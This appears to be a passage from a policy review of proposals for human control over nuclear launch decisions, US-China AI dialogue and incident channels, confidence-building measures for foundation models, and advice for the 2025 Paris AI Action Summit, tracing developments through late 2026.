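Depp and Scharre saw an advantage in putting human control into law, because a later administration more willing to take risks could not then drop the policy by itself. They found a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defenses. A bipartisan bill from April 2023, which did not become law, would have denied funding to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

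Congress has since enacted something weaker. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists that section of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 under the heading "Sense of Congress", a label for statements of opinion that usually create no legal duty. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's statement of US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". That principle applies to the steps after a decision. The statement does not require a person to assess the warning on which the president acts, or cut off money for a system that breaks the rule.

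The next year's act, which became law in December 2025, dealt with missile numbers, bombers and new warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists the act's notable nuclear provisions, and none of them is about AI or human control.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Even if the ban on AI launch decisions became law, software could still produce the recommendation that a president approves.

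The House version is less specific and mainly instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive. The House passed it 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war in Iran. In mid-October the full Senate had still not passed its bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

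### The 2026 follow-up and the US-China statement

*War on the Rocks* asked Depp and Scharre to revisit their article in June 2026. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work on it continued, and they mention the use of AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. But the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

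Shanahan, who lists the 2024 article among the early studies of the subject, argues that AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An error in one could spread through others before anyone noticed. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped the assessment they received.

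Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That would usefully add to Depp and Scharre's questions, which mostly concern systems that people already know are part of a nuclear decision. In their 2024 article, they foresee AI in intelligence analysis and ask when it is appropriate, but they don't explain how a president would find out that it had been used.

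On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp had argued for China's agreement and call it a valuable first step. When they published their first article, there had only been rumors of a US-Chinese agreement on the subject.

The Lima statement is narrower than the American policy of 2022 because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. Lin's chain of software, with a leader making the final decision, would satisfy it. Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying. Lin considers limits on military AI fundamentally unverifiable, since satellites cannot see software and inspectors could not be sure what a computer was running. This is a strong objection to relying on such a promise for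 protection against a rival. It matters less for Depp and Scharre's demand that the United States adopt stricter rules for its own forces, because those rules would reduce the risk of an American accident whatever China did.

By July 2026 all five permanent members of the Security Council had endorsed some form of human control, the principle Depp had wanted them to adopt together. India and Pakistan had made similar statements. But the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to implement the principle.

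## AI talks with China and other diplomatic proposals

Depp's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI*, published in *The Diplomat* in April 2024, discusses the working group that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to form when they met in California in November 2023. Five months after that meeting, the two governments had made little progress in defining the group. Depp thought it could still make relations between the two countries more stable, and might help revive deadlocked talks elsewhere, such as those of the UN's expert group.

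Depp expected regular, reliable contact to be the hardest thing to achieve, because both governments had political reasons to use the meetings for complaints. China would object to American export controls, and the United States would want to raise the use of AI in human rights abuses in China. He accepted that these subjects would come up, but since a working group could not settle them, he wanted the delegates to move on quickly to matters of shared interest.

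### Depp's agenda

Depp would begin with standards and procedures for testing civilian AI. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and he thought the group could build on its proposals. The group could develop new standards if the delegations included enough technical experts, but he thought sharing and agreeing on existing ones would be easier.

The two governments would also need to report safety incidents to each other in a way the other side would believe and act on. Depp calls this a key consideration but does not explain how to do it. A government told of a fault in a rival's system may suspect that the report is incomplete or meant to mislead.

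On military matters, he suggests starting with a procedure for drones that lose contact with their operators while American and Chinese ships are in the same area, where a malfunction could look like an attack. The two navies often meet in the Western Pacific, and will probably bring more autonomous craft with them.

Human control of nuclear launches is the most difficult item. Both governments had already endorsed the principle, so Depp wanted them to explain to each other how they would put it into practice. Biden and Xi did not do this in their November 2024 statement.

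Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, another response to the 2023 meeting, takes much the same approach and would also keep export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance off the agenda. But it describes a common understanding on nuclear launch decisions as a possible early win, whereas Depp expected difficulty. Its other topics include ways to share sensitive data for work on climate and disease, and compatible labels for AI-generated content.

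Brookings was more accurate about nuclear weapons, since the leaders agreed on the principle within the year. Experienced officials also seem to rank the subject as Brookings did. In 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible topics for talks with China. Only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. Six experts involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. The poll is only suggestive, because it had just 13 respondents, mostly Kimmel's own contacts. Depp's caution still applies to the harder task he set, explaining how human control would work.

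### Separating civilian tests from security

Depp wanted to start with tests because military AI systems were rare, so testing standards mostly affected civilians, and because he thought delegates would speak more candidly if they left security out. By 2026 the first reason was weaker, since the Pentagon was using AI in war planning and general-purpose models had become a security concern even without a military customer.

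On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes what followed. Anthropic set up a project to help selected organizations protect their systems, but included none from China, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

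A safety test of such a model has to measure how well it can break into computers. Beijing would learn from the results how useful an American model could be to an attacker, so neither government could treat an exchange of results as purely civilian.

The two sides could still carry out part of Depp's idea by sharing methods and keeping their results to themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose that officials exchange techniques for assessing three dangers before a model's release: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could severely damage critical infrastructure. These are security risks, but officials can discuss them as technical problems. Some methods would have to stay secret, since a good technique for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse them.

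### Exchange or negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to involve no bargaining. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had suggested agreements to place some limits on AI development in both countries. They reply that this would turn the dialogue into arms control, for which there is too little trust. They prefer "parallel" action, in which each government hears what the other does and adopts whatever it finds useful. They cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, because neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

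This works well for testing, since a government gains from better tests of its own models whatever its rival does. It would not be enough for Depp's naval procedure, because if a drone loses contact between two fleets, both crews need to follow the same rule, and somebody has to negotiate it.

Existing military channels could take on that job. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a permanent body modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They would leave military AI in the physical world to the maritime forum and other defense channels. The new body would define AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents.

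The reviews come closest to solving the credibility problem that Depp did not resolve. A government that expects questions about an incident has some reason to report it accurately, although it could still withhold the evidence.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, within weeks of Depp's essay. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which Depp had wanted to leave until later. The Americans sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, much as Depp had feared.

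The governments then held no further AI safety dialogue for about two years. Depp's method could not fully protect against such a gap, because it deals with disputes within the talks. As Kimmel points out, outside events have ended many US-China dialogues. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks even on subjects that had little to do with the visit, such as climate change.

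MacCarthy and Schonander identify the Mythos announcement as the turning point. After President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. The talks therefore left out the main grievance, as Depp had advised. However, the officials were meeting for trade talks, and China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first held under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Disputes over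 tariffs could therefore disrupt the AI talks.

Xi visited Washington that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

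In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is very close to the first item on Depp's agenda. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A week after the speech, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Having a channel also doesn't ensure that anyone will answer. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary called his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not answer.

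Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would extend well beyond nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he referred to "any military decisions" at one point in the interview and "no major military operation" at another. The narrower version might not cover a single strike by an autonomous drone.

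The governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but there is no known public report that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures

Some of these ideas appear in an earlier paper, on which Depp is one of 23 listed authors. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the results of a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society worked in small groups to design confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of conflict through misunderstanding.

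The workshop was about foundation models, large general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many tasks. UN talks on autonomous weapons mostly do not cover these systems, because a model that summarizes intelligence or generates images is not obviously a weapon. Voluntary measures can include them and, like the norms Depp favored, are easier to revise than a treaty.

Shoker and colleagues illustrate the danger with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged it to be civilian, but trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not pass on his assessment. In such a case, a foreign government may struggle to tell whether a person or a machine was responsible, and a hotline would let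 it ask.

| Measure | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct lines for explaining who or what caused an incident | A government may not answer |
| Incident sharing | A common record of failures and near misses | Nobody has agreed what counts as an incident |
| System cards | Published accounts of a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders can rarely check them, and rivals may misreport |
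| Provenance and watermarks | Technical marks that trace AI-generated content to its source | People can remove or forge watermarks |
| Joint red teaming | Experts from several parties probe a model for dangerous abilities | Needs a degree of trust |
| Table-top exercises | Officials rehearse their response to an imagined crisis | Hard to organize between rivals |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Common examples of dangerous requests that models should refuse | Export rules restrict some weapons information |

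Governments could also publish how they test and approve military AI, which would reveal less than publishing details of the systems themselves. Depp's testing proposal would be workable because it similarly separates methods from results.

The paper does not convincingly explain why rivals would take part. Participants suggested offering access to shared data and testing facilities to states that accept monitoring. But Shoker and colleagues concede that this may not attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

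Depp is a named author of the paper but may not support every measure in it. According to its authorship note, each author contributed ideas, writing or editorial advice, and the claims do not represent the views of their organizations. The note does not list Depp's specific contribution.

### Advice for the Paris summit

In late 2024 Depp and three CNAS colleagues advised France on the AI Action Summit it was to host in Paris the following February. Depp, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris*, argue that earlier meetings had produced enough declarations. They make five recommendations:

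- Governments should work together on evaluating models and agree when a model needs evaluation before release.
- They should agree on how to define thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and use them to decide which models need closer oversight.
- They should support research on verifying how developers train models and use computing power, without exposing secrets.
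- Specialized bodies such as the World Health Organization should handle AI within their own fields, and the UN should concentrate on issues that cut across them.
- The summit should avoid negotiating a single consensus statement and aim for practical results, such as an online platform for experts and a public list of undesired uses of AI.

Depp's plan for talks with China depended on each side believing the other, a weakness that the verification proposal addresses. But the verification techniques were not ready, so the guidance recommends more research. The techniques would also verify facts about training and computing more easily than a report of an accident.

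Compute thresholds spare most developers from extra scrutiny, and new abilities have often appeared first in the largest training runs. But better algorithms can later give a smaller model the same abilities, and that model might then escape review. The 2023 workshop paper warned that better algorithms and further training would also weaken controls on hardware.

France turned the summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, from safety toward the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that safety was left to side events. The summit also produced a joint declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, although Depp and colleagues had advised against such declarations. About 60 countries supported it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to, according to Just Security's *Key Takeaways from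 the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

The refusals support the advice against devoting a summit to one text, but they do not show that the practical program would have done better. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticize European regulation, and a government with that view would hardly have welcomed international compute thresholds.
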